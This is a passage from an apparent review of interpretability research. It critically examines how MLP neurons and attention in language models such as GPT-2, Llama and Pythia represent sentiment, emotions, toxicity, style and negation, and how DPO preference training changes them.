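Only DAS reached 53.5%, and it had an advantage because its training maximises the same effect that the patching test measures. It learned from the templates rather than the real reviews, so it did not simply memorise the test. But, as Tigges and colleagues acknowledge, this kind of training can find a direction that pushes the model into states no ordinary text produces. The other four methods avoid this danger, and patching with their directions reversed only between one in eight and one in six verdicts. Each figure comes from the layer that gave the best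 result. One direction therefore clearly affects the verdict on real reviews, but how much of the verdict it controls depends heavily on the method used to find it.

None of this requires an MLP, because positive and negative adjectives already form separate groups in GPT-2's token embeddings, before any sublayer has run. An MLP could matter for sentiment that depends on context. In the patching results on real reviews, the patch tended to work best near the middle of the network, which is slight evidence of such sentiment.

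### Sentiment at commas and names

Tigges and colleagues then traced how sentiment reaches the point where the model uses it. They gave Pythia-2.8B short stories in which one person loves parties, another hates them, and both receive an invitation to a gala. The text ends with "John feels very", and the model has to predict either "excited" or "nervous".

The model attends partly to the word "hates", but the most important attention heads read mainly from the comma after "John hates parties". These heads copied information from the comma to the second "John" and to "feels", where later heads read it. Patching the phrases while holding the commas fixed shrank the gap between the logits of "excited" and "nervous" by 38%. Patching only the commas shrank it by 37%, and patching both shrank it by 75%. The researchers froze the attention patterns so that the model could not compensate by attending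 elsewhere. When they inserted irrelevant sentences about hats and bicycles, the punctuation became more important. With no filler, patching the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrases, and with 22 tokens of filler it had 1.15 times the effect.

"Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models" tested the DAS direction on real film reviews by ablation, using only reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8B had classified correctly. Removing the direction from every token at every layer lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%. Since guessing would give 50%, the model lost 38 of its 50 points above chance, or 76%. Removing the direction only at the commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, which is 36% of the above-chance accuracy and nearly half of the full effect. Removing random directions made a difference of less than 1%. Replacing the entire comma vector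 with an average comma vector lowered accuracy by 19 points, so almost all the information this task needed from the comma lay along the DAS direction.

Researchers probing a model for sentiment should look at punctuation and names as well as emotional words. A comma has no sentiment of its own, so attention must have brought any sentiment found there, or the information used to compute it, from other tokens.

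### What the MLPs add

Tigges and colleagues describe a circuit of nine attention heads for the film template in GPT-2 small. They say they focused "almost exclusively on attention heads rather than MLPs", so the absence of MLPs from the circuit is only weak evidence that MLPs contribute little.

An appendix to the paper briefly examines neurons in GPT-2 small. Most have output vectors that barely align with the sentiment direction, but a few align strongly. One, in layer 6, seems to fire on "however" or "on the other hand" after something negative, and another fires on "hesitate" after a negation. Neurons like these would write sentiment that depends on context, which is the kind of computation we would want to find in an MLP. But these descriptions have the weaknesses of any based on top-activating texts, and nobody ablated the neurons to measure their effect on the model.

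Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, tested attention and MLPs separately. They gave ten models short accounts of events whose writers had reported what they felt, and asked the models to name the emotion from a list of 13. For each kind of sublayer, they patched its outputs from one account into another with a different emotion, at the last token and over five neighbouring layers at a time. In Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, patching attention transferred the emotion only around layers 9 to 11. Patching MLPs worked slightly later, and the same order held across the ten models. Layer 9 is also where the last token begins to attend to the emotional words in the account. They suggest that attention gathers the emotional information, which the MLPs just after it process.

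That is plausible, but an MLP output taken from a sad account may transfer sadness merely because the sublayer passed on what it received. The experiment shows that MLP outputs carry emotion and that later layers use it, but not how much of that emotion the MLPs computed themselves. A window of five layers in a 16-layer model also makes it hard to tell which sublayer came first.

### Neurons that fire for one emotion

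A more direct approach is to look for MLP neurons that fire mainly for one emotion and switch them off. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have “Emotion Neurons”?*, did this in the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1. They had another model write dialogues that each expressed one of six emotions, and counted how often every neuron fired on each kind. If p_e is the share of a neuron's firing that falls on emotion e, its entropy is

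H = −Σ p_e log p_e

A neuron's entropy is low when it fires mostly for one emotion. Lee and colleagues used the term "emotion neurons" for the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. In the 8B model, they found the most for anger (1,882) and the fewest for surprise (1,070).

Switching them off had uneven effects. Without its disgust neurons, the 8B model's accuracy at recognising disgust fell from 96.11% to 37.22%. Switching off its happiness neurons barely changed its accuracy on happiness, and switching off its anger neurons slightly improved its accuracy on anger. In the 70B model, accuracy on disgust hardly changed, while accuracy on surprise fell from 93.17% to 73.83%. Lee and colleagues suggest that other neurons take over when one group is missing. This may well be true, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because emotion neurons with backups could explain either a drop in accuracy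 or no drop. A simpler possible explanation is that the selection method is poor. The entropy score ignores how strongly a neuron fires and what its output vector does, so it can pick neurons that are selective but unimportant.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?*, had similar trouble with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Setting the emotion neurons they had identified to zero raised accuracy for five of the six emotions, by as much as 7.9 points for anger. They therefore developed another method, which turns down the 10% of neurons whose average activation differs most between texts with the target emotion and other texts, and turns them down further if accuracy does not fall. This lowered accuracy for all six emotions, by 8 to 14 points.

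The drop also appeared in texts they had not used for tuning. But increasing the strength of an intervention until the model gets worse will usually make it worse on other texts too, whatever the neurons do. None of the three masking methods they report applies the same strength to a random 10% of neurons, a comparison that would settle whether the choice of neurons matters.

Zheng and colleagues' entropy formula also differs from Lee and colleagues' in using the raw firing rates without scaling them to add up to one. As printed, it gives a score of 0.04 to a neuron that fires on 0.1% of tokens for every emotion, and 0.36 to one that fires on 30% of angry tokens and no others. Lower scores indicate greater selectivity, so the nearly silent neuron would count as the more selective. This may be why the two studies disagree about where emotion neurons are. Lee and colleagues found them mostly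 in the middle layers of the 8B model, whereas Zheng and colleagues found few in the first 25 of its 32 layers and the most at the top. The studies also used different dialogues, which could also explain the disagreement.

### An emotion circuit in Llama 3.2

In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied how a model expresses emotions rather than how it recognises them, and they chose neurons by their outputs. Their main model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They started from 160 neutral everyday scenarios, each with a good, a neutral and a bad outcome, which gave 480 event descriptions without emotion words. The model received each description six times, each time with an instruction to express a different emotion, such as "Always reply in anger".

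The researchers recorded the residual stream at the last token before the reply. For every event, they subtracted the average of the six versions to cancel out the event itself, then averaged what remained for each emotion to get one direction u_e per emotion and layer. The six versions differ only in the instruction, so u_e may represent "told to reply angrily" more than anger as a property of a situation. It separates the emotions perfectly even in the model's first layer, which is consistent with this. But adding the direction without any instruction produced the right emotional style in 91.22% of replies to new events, so it represents more than the presence of the word "anger" in the prompt.

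To find the neurons behind the direction, Wang and colleagues scored each one by

c_j = a_j (v_j · u_e)

which is the neuron's contribution along the emotion direction, as in the decomposition described earlier. Unlike entropy, this score measures what a neuron writes. They then set the top-scoring neurons in every layer to zero and added up, over all layers, how far the stream still pointed along the emotion direction. The total dropped sharply when they removed two to four neurons per layer and then levelled off, even when they removed 128. Random neurons had almost no effect.

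Much of this result follows from the arithmetic. Setting neuron j to zero removes a_j v_j from the residual stream, which lowers the projection at that layer by exactly c_j. The researchers had picked the neurons with the largest c_j, which guaranteed both a steep initial drop and a contrast with random neurons. The removed component is also absent from later layers, where the emotion directions are nearly parallel (similarity usually above 0.90), so the total counts the same loss repeatedly.

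The experiment still shows that a handful of neurons account for a large share of what the MLPs write along the direction, and that the neurons chosen on one set of events remain large contributors on another. The arithmetic guaranteed neither result. But the experiment does not show that the model needs these neurons in order to sound angry, because the ablation score is only a projection. Testing that would require reading the replies after the ablation.

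Wang and colleagues did judge replies in the opposite experiment, where they raised activations. For each emotion, they assembled a circuit with an average of ten components per sublayer, and pushed its neurons and attention heads towards their usual values for that emotion. The prompts didn't ask for an emotion, but GPT-4o-mini classified 99.65% of the replies as having the right style. Steering with a single direction achieved 91.22%, and asking the model for the emotion worked about 99% of the time.

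Surprise accounts for nearly two-thirds of the gap between steering's 91.22% and the circuit's 99.65%. Steering succeeded in only 67.71% of surprise cases, while the circuit succeeded in all of them. The two methods also differ in strength and in the layers they modify, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of choosing particular neurons. The circuit includes attention heads, so its score does not measure the MLPs alone. The circuits for different emotions shared only about 6% of their neurons but 45% of their heads. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that the MLPs handle particular emotions while attention spreads emotional context in general. But a layer has thousands of neurons and only a few dozen heads, so two selections of heads would overlap more by chance alone.

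The results on a second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, are much weaker. Steering worked for happiness and surprise, but it succeeded in fewer than 5% of cases for each of the other four emotions. The circuit, at double strength, reached 66.18% overall and only 18% for anger. The researchers suspect that safety training makes the model resist negative emotions. They also report the same pattern of a few dominant neurons, but in their data the effect keeps growing as more neurons are removed. For anger, removing two neurons per layer lowered the score by 100, removing 128 lowered it by 657, and removing 512 lowered it by 837.

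The attention heads did even worse against the random control. Removing one random head per layer lowered the score by 129, more than removing the chosen head did for five of the six emotions. The MLP neurons passed that control easily, since removing 512 random ones per layer lowered the score by only 42. But the evidence for a small emotion circuit comes from only one 3-billion-parameter model.

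### Emotion vectors in larger models

The most extensive study of a large model is *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), by Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues from Anthropic. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who felt one of 171 emotions, and averaged the residual stream over the stories for each emotion. They then subtracted the average over all emotions and removed patterns that also appeared in neutral text, which left one vector per emotion. These vectors vary most along an axis from unpleasant to pleasant, which correlates at 0.81 with human ratings. The sentiment direction in GPT-2 may be a crude version of this axis. A second axis roughly follows the intensity of the emotion.

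The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol and asks for more. When the researchers changed the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active in the later layers, although the message remained cheerful. The vectors also affect the model's choices. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs of activities and used its choices to give each activity an Elo rating, as in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised its rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303.

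They found a parallel to the commas in the colon that marks the start of the model's turn, just before its reply. The emotion vectors at that colon predicted the emotion of the reply better (a correlation of 0.87) than those at the end of the user's message (0.59). They found no vector that tracked a character's mood continuously. The activations reflected whichever emotion was relevant to the current stretch of text, and the model could presumably retrieve other emotional information from earlier tokens. The researchers stress that these findings don't imply that the model feels anything.

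All of these measurements come from the residual stream, so they show that a large model represents emotions and uses them, but not that its MLPs compute them. The same limit applies to related work on smaller models. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found emotion vectors in nine models, and the emotions were most clearly separated about halfway through the layers. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) steered a model along a line from joy to anger. Three raters who did not know the condition agreed that the tone had shifted as intended, but the angry text was mostly garbled profanity.

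Researchers have also studied individual neurons in models that process speech. In *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Schuller and Sisman compared four ways of selecting emotion neurons, including by firing frequency and by entropy, and intervened on the selected neurons in three models. They report causal evidence of emotion-sensitive neurons in all three.

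## Toxic language and preference training

Most of the emotion studies chose neurons by when they fire, while research on toxic language (insults, slurs and obscenity) has mostly started from neurons' output vectors. Researchers have also tracked these vectors through a second round of training meant to make the model less abusive. This makes toxicity the best-studied case of tone in MLP sublayers.

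### Turning up harmless vectors

Geva and colleagues had found that many output vectors promote words with a common theme, so they searched GPT-2 for vectors that promote words such as "safe" and "thank". They picked ten by hand in less than five minutes. They then fixed the activations of those ten neurons at 3, a fairly high value, and had the model continue 1,225 prompts that tend to provoke extremely toxic text. Perspective API, an automatic toxicity rater, classed 58.5% of the continuations as toxic without this change and 30.8% with it. Blocking a list of banned words reduced the figure only to 46.9%.

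They also tried ten vectors that promoted words the rater had graded as non-toxic, without requiring a friendly theme. These lowered the figure only to 52.7%. This rough control suggests that forcing ten inoffensive neurons to fire is not enough by itself. The hand-picked vectors made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity from 21.7 to 25.3. The experiment shows that promoting friendly words can make abusive ones less likely, but it doesn't identify where the abusive ones come from.

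### Finding the toxic vectors

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked for toxic vectors in GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers and 98,304 MLP neurons.

They first trained a linear probe on 561,808 online comments labeled toxic or non-toxic. The probe's input was the last layer's residual stream, averaged over all tokens, and it classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. Most online comments are non-toxic, so a classifier that labeled every comment non-toxic would also score well. They then compared the direction given by the probe's weights with every MLP output vector in the model and kept the 128 vectors with the highest cosine similarity to it.

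The logit lens showed which words these vectors promote. The closest match to the probe, neuron 770 in layer 19, promotes swear words along with "garbage" and "trash". Others promote "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", or "disgrace", "shameful" and "coward", and one promotes sexual terms. The MLPs seem to have separate vectors for several kinds of toxicity, which the probe combines into one property.

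Lee and colleagues suppressed toxicity by subtracting one vector at a time from the last layer's residual stream while the model continued 1,199 provocative prompts. Subtracting the probe direction lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.245, and subtracting the output vector of neuron 770 lowered it to 0.305. With a vector subtracted, the model continued "You are such a piece of" with "work". Perplexity rose from 21.7 to between 23 and 24.

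This is weaker evidence about neuron 770 than it looks. Subtracting α times its output vector v lowers the score of each word w by α (e_w · v), if we ignore the final normalisation. The logit lens ranked the words by e_w · v, so the swear words at the top of the list had to lose the most. The subtraction also happened whether or not the neuron had fired. The result shows that the direction controls toxic words, but not that GPT-2 normally uses this neuron to produce them.

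Lee and colleagues also measured where in the network toxic words come from. They took 295 prompts that GPT-2 continues with one particular swear word and applied the logit lens before and after each sublayer. The largest increases in the word's probability all came from MLP sublayers.

### What preference training changes

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of continuations, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one while keeping the model close to its original version. For a preferred continuation y₊ and a rejected one y₋, the quantity it minimises is

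loss = −log σ( β [ log(π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)) − log(π(y₋)/π₀(y₋)) ] )

where π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ the probability under the frozen original, and β a constant.

Lee and colleagues made 24,576 such pairs from Wikipedia sentences. In each pair, GPT-2 generated the preferred continuation without steering and the rejected one while steered towards toxicity. They steered with the same probe that had identified the toxic vectors, so the training pushed the model away from the direction they later studied. Preference data from human raters might have different effects.

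Training lowered the toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 but barely changed the parameters. Every weight vector, including the toxic output vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original value. Training did change how strongly the toxic vectors' neurons fired on the provocative prompts.

The proposed explanation is that training adds a small offset vector δ to the residual stream x. For a neuron with input vector k, this changes the input to the activation function from k · x to k · x + k · δ. If k · δ is negative enough, the neuron does not fire, even though its input and output vectors have not changed.

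The offset comes largely from tiny shifts in the output vectors of earlier MLPs. Most of these shifts point away from δ, but GPT-2's activation function, GELU, gives an idle neuron a slightly negative activation instead of zero. Multiplying a shift away from δ by a negative activation produces a push along δ, and these small pushes add up across thousands of idle neurons.

### How much the toxic neurons explain

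Lee and colleagues showed that the toxic neurons activate less after preference training, but not that this is why the model stops producing toxic words. An offset could also lower the scores of toxic words without acting through any toxic neuron, as subtracting the probe direction did.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested this by activation patching. They used DPO to train GPT-2 medium and three newer models with gated MLPs on the same kind of pairs. In each original model, they set the 256 neurons closest to the toxicity probe to their average activations after training, changing nothing else. If quieting these neurons were the main mechanism, toxicity should have fallen nearly as far as it did with DPO.

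| Model | Original toxicity | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | Share of DPO's effect | All four groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% | 0.138 |

The toxic neurons explain about a quarter of the reduction in toxicity from preference training in GPT-2, the model on which the original account is based, and much less in Llama and Gemma. These figures don't measure how much of the original toxicity passes through the 256 neurons. Measuring that would require an ablation.

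The last column shows Yang and colleagues' alternative. They measured how much each neuron's contribution along the toxic direction changed during training. They kept the neurons whose contribution fell and sorted them into four groups by whether the output vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether the average activation was positive or negative before training. Patching all four groups lowered toxicity about as much as DPO did, or more.

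The four groups together are simply all the neurons that moved in the helpful direction, between 52% and 58% of the total, because two signs with two values each cover every possible case. The rest moved the other way, and patching only those made every model more toxic (0.853 in GPT-2). Yang and colleagues selected the neurons by the direction of their change, so it is unsurprising that patching the helpful half can reduce toxicity more than the full training, which includes both halves. They also found almost no correlation between a neuron's change in activation and its alignment with the probe, and call the changes "largely random". These results suggest that training makes many small changes that nearly cancel, leaving a slight net shift away from toxicity.

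Two patching results are puzzling. In Mistral, patching one group of about 71,000 neurons lowered the score by only 0.005, a tenth of the drop from patching the 256 toxic neurons, so the effects clearly don't add up neuron by neuron. In Llama, log-perplexity stayed at 1.94 after half the neurons were patched, although fixing that many at constant values should ruin the model's language. Perhaps the patch added each neuron's average change instead of replacing its activation.

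A second experiment avoids the selection problem because it does not use the trained model. Yang and colleagues changed the activations of 55% of the neurons in the original models by about 1%, always in the direction that reduces their contribution to toxicity. This reduced toxicity as much as DPO did in Llama and more than DPO did in the other three models, though the output matched reference text somewhat less well. Small changes to about half the neurons are therefore enough to match DPO's effect on toxicity, at least when they are all in the direction that reduces it.

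As the 2024 account claimed, the toxic output vectors remain almost unchanged in all four models, and training reduces toxicity through small changes spread over many neurons. But the account was wrong that training works mainly by making the toxic neurons less active.

All of these results use a single direction for toxicity. Yang and colleagues also tried three directions in GPT-2, roughly for obscenities, mild insults and sexual terms. About 75% of the output vectors pointed towards toxicity on at least one of them and away from it on another. The four groups then no longer applied, since a single neuron could make the text less obscene and more insulting.

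### A stored vector and its use

DPO barely changed the output vectors, which are stored in the weights, but it did change the activations, which depend on the text and on everything earlier in the network. The logit lens therefore gives almost the same lists of obscene words for GPT-2's output vectors before and after DPO, although the model produced far more profanity before. These lists show which words a neuron would promote if it fired, but not how often it fires or how much the output depends on it.

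The stored vectors also remain usable. When Lee and colleagues made a few toxic neurons easier to activate in the trained model, its toxicity returned to about the original level. Geva and colleagues had given a similar warning about their own intervention, which they thought changes only how strongly the stored information shows in the output.

Some newer methods try to remove the information itself. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) also trains on preferred and rejected continuations, but the training is meant to make the two indistinguishable in the model's internal vectors, token by token. Other methods still adjust activations. In models that take both images and text, *SGM* (2025) turns down MLP neurons chosen by how strongly they respond to toxic inputs. The patching results suggest that a small set of such neurons may miss much of what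 makes a model's output toxic.

### Formality, slang and dialect

Lai, Hangya and Fraser (2024), in *Style-Specific Neurons for Steering LLMs in Text Style Transfer*, had Llama-3 rewrite sentences in the opposite style, such as turning informal text into formal text. They collected the most active MLP neurons for each style and discarded those shared by both styles. The overlap can be a serious problem. When neurons were selected with a method designed to find language-specific neurons, nearly 95% of those for Democratic and Republican text were the same.

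Switching off the source style's neurons helped slightly. The share of polite sentences that became impolite rose from 14.8% to 19.4%, and the share of informal sentences that became formal rose from 80.0% to 80.5%. Switching off the target style's neurons lowered success in all four directions tested, by 3 to 14 points. General damage would not explain why switching off one set helps and switching off the other hurts, so the neurons do have some specific effect on style. But both interventions made the text less fluent.

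In the residual stream, informality is easier to control. Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, compared literal and slang uses of the same words, such as "fire" and "sick", in English, Hebrew and Russian. Of the 100 SAE features most associated with slang in each language, ten appeared on all three lists at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-IT. With shuffled labels, the overlap averaged 0.74 features and never exceeded seven. Steering with the ten shared features made the output less formal in all three languages and in six others, including Japanese and Amharic, that were not used to find them. These features do not necessarily come from MLPs. No single feature worked as a "slang neuron"; one was right 97% of the time when it fired but detected only 24% of the slang.

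*Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?* (Elozeiri, Abassy and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of intervention in two Arabic models, ALLaM-7B and Fanar-1-9B. Arabic speakers use regional dialects in conversation and Modern Standard Arabic in formal writing, and the models tend to slip into the formal variety. The researchers selected MLP neurons that fire often for some varieties and rarely for others, then multiplied the activations of the target dialect's neurons by two in ALLaM and four in Fanar. In a separate intervention, they added the average difference in activations between dialect sentences and their formal equivalents to the residual stream.

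When the prompt was already in Egyptian dialect, both methods raised ALLaM's score for producing the right dialect, from 0.306 to 0.468 with the neurons and to 0.512 with the vector. For Saudi and Syrian prompts, the neurons slightly lowered ALLaM's score, while the vector raised it. When the prompt was in formal Arabic, the neurons left the score at zero. The vector produced some dialect, with a score of 0.215 for Egyptian in ALLaM and 0.059 in Fanar.

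Elozeiri and colleagues attribute the difference to the selected neurons' limited coverage. These neurons make up less than 1% of the MLP neurons, and their output vectors account for only 5% to 21% of the dialect direction. That probably explains part of the difference, but the two interventions also work differently. Multiplying an activation does almost nothing if it is close to zero, and neurons selected for firing on dialect are likely to have activations close to zero on a formal prompt. Adding a vector works whether or not any neuron has fired. A fairer test would set the neurons to the values they usually have in dialect text, as Wang and colleagues did with their emotion circuits.

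## Negation

Obscene or formal text usually contains words that mark it as such, so a model can often recognize it by adding up what each word contributes. A model can also recall a fact this way. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give the example "The Colosseum is in the country of", where "Colosseum" and "country" each independently raise the score of "Italy".

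The effect of "not" on the next word depends on the word it negates. After "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", the model should score "dog" above "frog", but after "An animal that is not a mammal is a", it should score "frog" higher. If "not" added a fixed amount to each word's score, any advantage it gave "dog" over "frog" in the first prompt would count against the right answer in the second. The model has to combine "not" with the word it applies to, as with "not terrible" in the toy example. Negation is therefore a good test of whether MLPs compute anything from the context that attention brings them.

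### Words whose sentiment reverses

Tigges and colleagues collected 27 examples of negated words, such as "doubt" in "Don't doubt it", and measured where each word lay along the sentiment direction after layer 1 and after layer 10 of GPT-2 small. The word's sentiment flipped between these layers in 78% to 100% of cases, depending on which of five methods they used to find the direction. In "You never fail", for instance, "fail" started out negative and became positive after a few layers. The median size of the flip ranged from 44% to 107%, so by most methods the new sentiment seems to be weaker than the old.

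The paper gives no figures for the same words without a negation, and some might have crossed the midpoint anyway, since a token's vector changes a lot over nine layers. The measurements are of the residual stream, so they can't show whether attention or the MLPs caused the flip. The researchers "suspect significant MLP involvement", and their best evidence is the neuron that fires on "hesitate" after a negation.

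To find out what activates neuron 1605 in layer 3 (L3N1605), researchers compared "I would not hesitate" with "I would always hesitate" and broke down the difference in the neuron's input by earlier component. Most of the difference came from three attention heads and the layer-2 MLP. One of the heads, L1H0, attends from "hesitate" to the previous word if that word is "not", but not if it is "always". Only a few neurons in the layer-2 MLP mattered, among them L2N1154, which fires on words like "not", "don't" and "no".

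L2N1154 is active at "hesitate" when the word follows "always" and inactive when it follows "not". If L2N1154 affects L3N1605 through its activity at that position, its output must suppress L3N1605 after "always", and the "not" that L1H0 brings in must remove that suppression by keeping L2N1154 inactive. That would be a nonlinear step of the kind the toy example needs, spread over two MLPs. But L2N1154 also fires on "not", and the other two heads, which are in layer 3, could carry that signal to "hesitate". The appendix does not separate the two routes.

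The paper lists other neurons with similarly narrow triggers. One in layer 5 fires on negative words after contractions such as "didn't", and one in layer 6 fires on "but" after "not bad". Perhaps GPT-2 reverses sentiment through many special cases rather than a general mechanism. Tigges and colleagues call their examples "anecdotal", which is fair, since they traced one pair of sentences and ablated none of the neurons.

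Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, studied the same model and located its sensitivity to negation in a few attention heads in layers 4 to 6. They patched and ablated only attention, so they could not have found a role for MLPs. They measured how much the probability of a target word changes between an affirmative sentence and its negation. Ablating the chosen heads moved this score one way on their own template sentences and slightly the other way on 360 pairs from an outside dataset. They attribute the reversal to differences between the two kinds of text, but the inconsistency makes it hard to say what the heads do.

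### Suppression and construction

Zhou and colleagues describe two ways a model could handle "an animal that is not an amphibian". In suppression, it promotes words for animals in general and then suppresses those for amphibians. In construction, it first builds a representation of "not an amphibian", perhaps something close to "mammal", which then promotes matching words. Earlier interpretability work found attention heads that suppress the words they attend to, which favours suppression, but Geva and colleagues' finding that MLPs mostly promote words fits construction better.

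Zhou and colleagues wrote 162 questions in four phrasings each, for a total of 648 prompts. Every negated prompt has a positive partner, such as "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a", and each prompt in a pair has one designated right answer. They tested six base models of around 7 billion parameters.

They used two measures. Let Δ be the logit of "dog" minus the logit of "frog". The model is accurate on the negated prompt if

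Δ(negated) > 0

and it is sensitive to the negation if

Δ(negated) > Δ(positive)

If Δ rises from −4 on the positive prompt to −1 on the negated one, "not" has shifted the model's output in the right direction, but the model still predicts "frog".

The models answered 92% to 97% of positive prompts correctly. The table gives their results on negated prompts, in percent. The last two columns show accuracy after two interventions on the later layers.

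| Model | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Accuracy with late attention disabled | Accuracy with late layers skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 50.5 | 97.4 | 67.8 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5 | 57.6 | 96.0 | 65.4 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3 | 55.7 | 95.2 | 64.2 | 59.6 |
| Gemma-2 | 49.7 | 97.5 | 66.1 | 59.7 |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 45.2 | 95.1 | 65.9 | 61.6 |
| OLMo-2 | 54.0 | 97.8 | 68.7 | 61.6 |

Sensitivity is an easy test to pass because any shift counts, however small. The positive prompts also contain "indeed", which may strengthen the positive answer, so removing that word could cause some of the shift. As a check, the researchers repeated the calculation 500 times with randomly chosen answer words, and the real answers gave a reliably larger shift. The models therefore react to "not", but about half the time the reaction is too small to change the answer.

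### Late attention heads that favour the wrong answer

Zhou and colleagues looked at checkpoints from OLMo-2's training and found that accuracy on negated prompts first fell sharply, then rose again and levelled off. The drop suggests that early in training the model learned to answer "frog" whenever it saw "amphibian", with or without a "not". Accuracy should not fall and recover this way if the model is merely guessing, which is one possible explanation for an accuracy near 50%.

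They trace this behavior to attention heads in the middle-to-late layers. To disable a head, they let each token attend only to itself and to the first token of the prompt, which heads tend to attend to when they are otherwise inactive. Between 64% and 80% of the last token's attention already goes to those two positions, so this disrupts the model less than setting the head's output to zero. They disable every head from a chosen layer through the last layer, trying each layer as the starting point.

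Disabling late attention from the best starting layer onward raised accuracy on negated prompts by 8 to 21 points, which is good evidence that late attention works against the negation. The gains are probably slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the best layer using the same prompts on which they measured the gain. Even with late attention disabled, every model still gets about a third of the negated prompts wrong, so late attention causes only some of the errors.

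The last column of the table gives some evidence about the MLPs, although Zhou and colleagues do not use it that way. It comes from applying the logit lens to an intermediate layer, which skips all later layers, including their MLPs. In all six models, this helped less than disabling attention. In Llama-3.1, disabling attention from layer 17 onwards gave 67.8%, while the best logit-lens reading at any layer gave 53.6%. Both interventions remove the late heads, but disabling attention leaves the late MLPs running, so those MLPs may contribute something useful. Another possible explanation is that the logit lens is a poor way to read the middle layers.

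### From "not" to the answer in Llama-3.1-8B

Zhou and colleagues then traced how Llama-3.1-8B processes negation. By about layer 4, a simple classifier that reads the residual stream at the end of the negated phrase can distinguish negated prompts from positive ones almost perfectly. By then, attention has copied information about "not" to the word it applies to. The classifier only needs to detect that a negation is present, which corresponds to N in the toy example. It can succeed even if the model has not yet reversed the word's meaning.

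Attention near layer 14 then carries the result to the last token, where the model makes its prediction. Disabling attention at that token in a narrow window of layers sharply reduced accuracy for windows around layer 14, improved it for windows around layer 17, where the unhelpful heads are, and barely changed it for much later ones. Patching in attention outputs from the positive prompt also pointed to the middle layers, and so did both experiments in Mistral-7B.

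Zhou and colleagues applied the logit lens to these attention outputs in layers 10 to 18. For "not gas" the outputs promoted "solid", for "not in Asia" they promoted "America", and for "not located near the ocean" they promoted "inland". A second language model judged the ten most promoted tokens in each layer. For more than 80% of prompts, it found at least one related to "not Y", where Y is the negated phrase. It found words related to Y itself among the most suppressed tokens for just over 30% of prompts. The researchers conclude that the model uses both methods but relies more on construction.

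That comparison favours construction because far more words are compatible with "not a gas" than are related to "gas", and every prompt had 90 chances to produce a compatible word (ten tokens at each of nine layers). The judge's instructions even accept "Remaining" as evidence for "not biodegradable", because what does not decompose remains. The same count on the positive prompts would show how often such words appear without negation. However, the related words peak at layer 14, which is also where disabling attention does the most damage, and chance would not produce that match.

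### What the MLPs contribute

The last step in their account belongs to the MLPs, and it has the thinnest evidence. Zhou and colleagues took the direction

d = e_dog − e_frog

where e_w is the unembedding vector of word w, and measured how far each MLP's output pushes along d. They compared this push in the negated prompt with the push in the positive prompt, and also with the push when attention was disabled. The MLPs that scored high in both comparisons lie at roughly layers 17 to 25.

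They then used sparse autoencoders trained on the outputs of these MLPs to split the push into features, and inspected about 50 features by hand for each of about 20 prompts. For 8 of the prompts, they found interpretable features that promote the right kind of answer, 13 in all. For the rest, either the features made no sense or the whole effect was in the reconstruction error, the part of the MLP's output that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. They did not ablate any of the 13 features.

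Even these 13 features may not have to do with negation. For "operating systems that are not open source", a feature in layer 21 promotes "Win", "Windows" and ".exe". The same feature would probably be just as useful in a sentence about Microsoft with no negation. For "not gases at room temperature", attention contributes "solid" and a feature in layer 22 promotes "metal" and "silver". On this account, an earlier component has already computed the meaning of "not a gas", and the MLP only adds examples.

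It is unclear where the model combines "not" with "gas". For fixed attention weights, and ignoring normalisation, the output of an attention head is a linear function of the vectors it reads. If the vector at "gas" were only the sum of a "gas" part and a "not" part, the head would output a transformed version of each, and the "not" part would be the same for every noun. That can't yield "solid" for one noun and "America" for another. One possibility is that the MLPs at the noun's position, between about layers 4 and 14, combine the two parts before attention heads read the result. Another is that some heads turn a word into its opposite and attend to it only when its vector is marked with a "not", in which case the nonlinearity comes from the attention weights.

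Zhou and colleagues examined only MLPs after layer 14. They did not examine the MLPs that run after information about "not" reaches the noun and before the result leaves it. The toy example would put the flip in those MLPs, and Tigges and colleagues found their "hesitate" neuron there. Zhou and colleagues' results therefore neither confirm nor refute the claim that MLPs compute negation. They weakly support a more modest claim, that late MLPs turn a negated meaning into suitable words.

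### 256 neurons in Gemma 3

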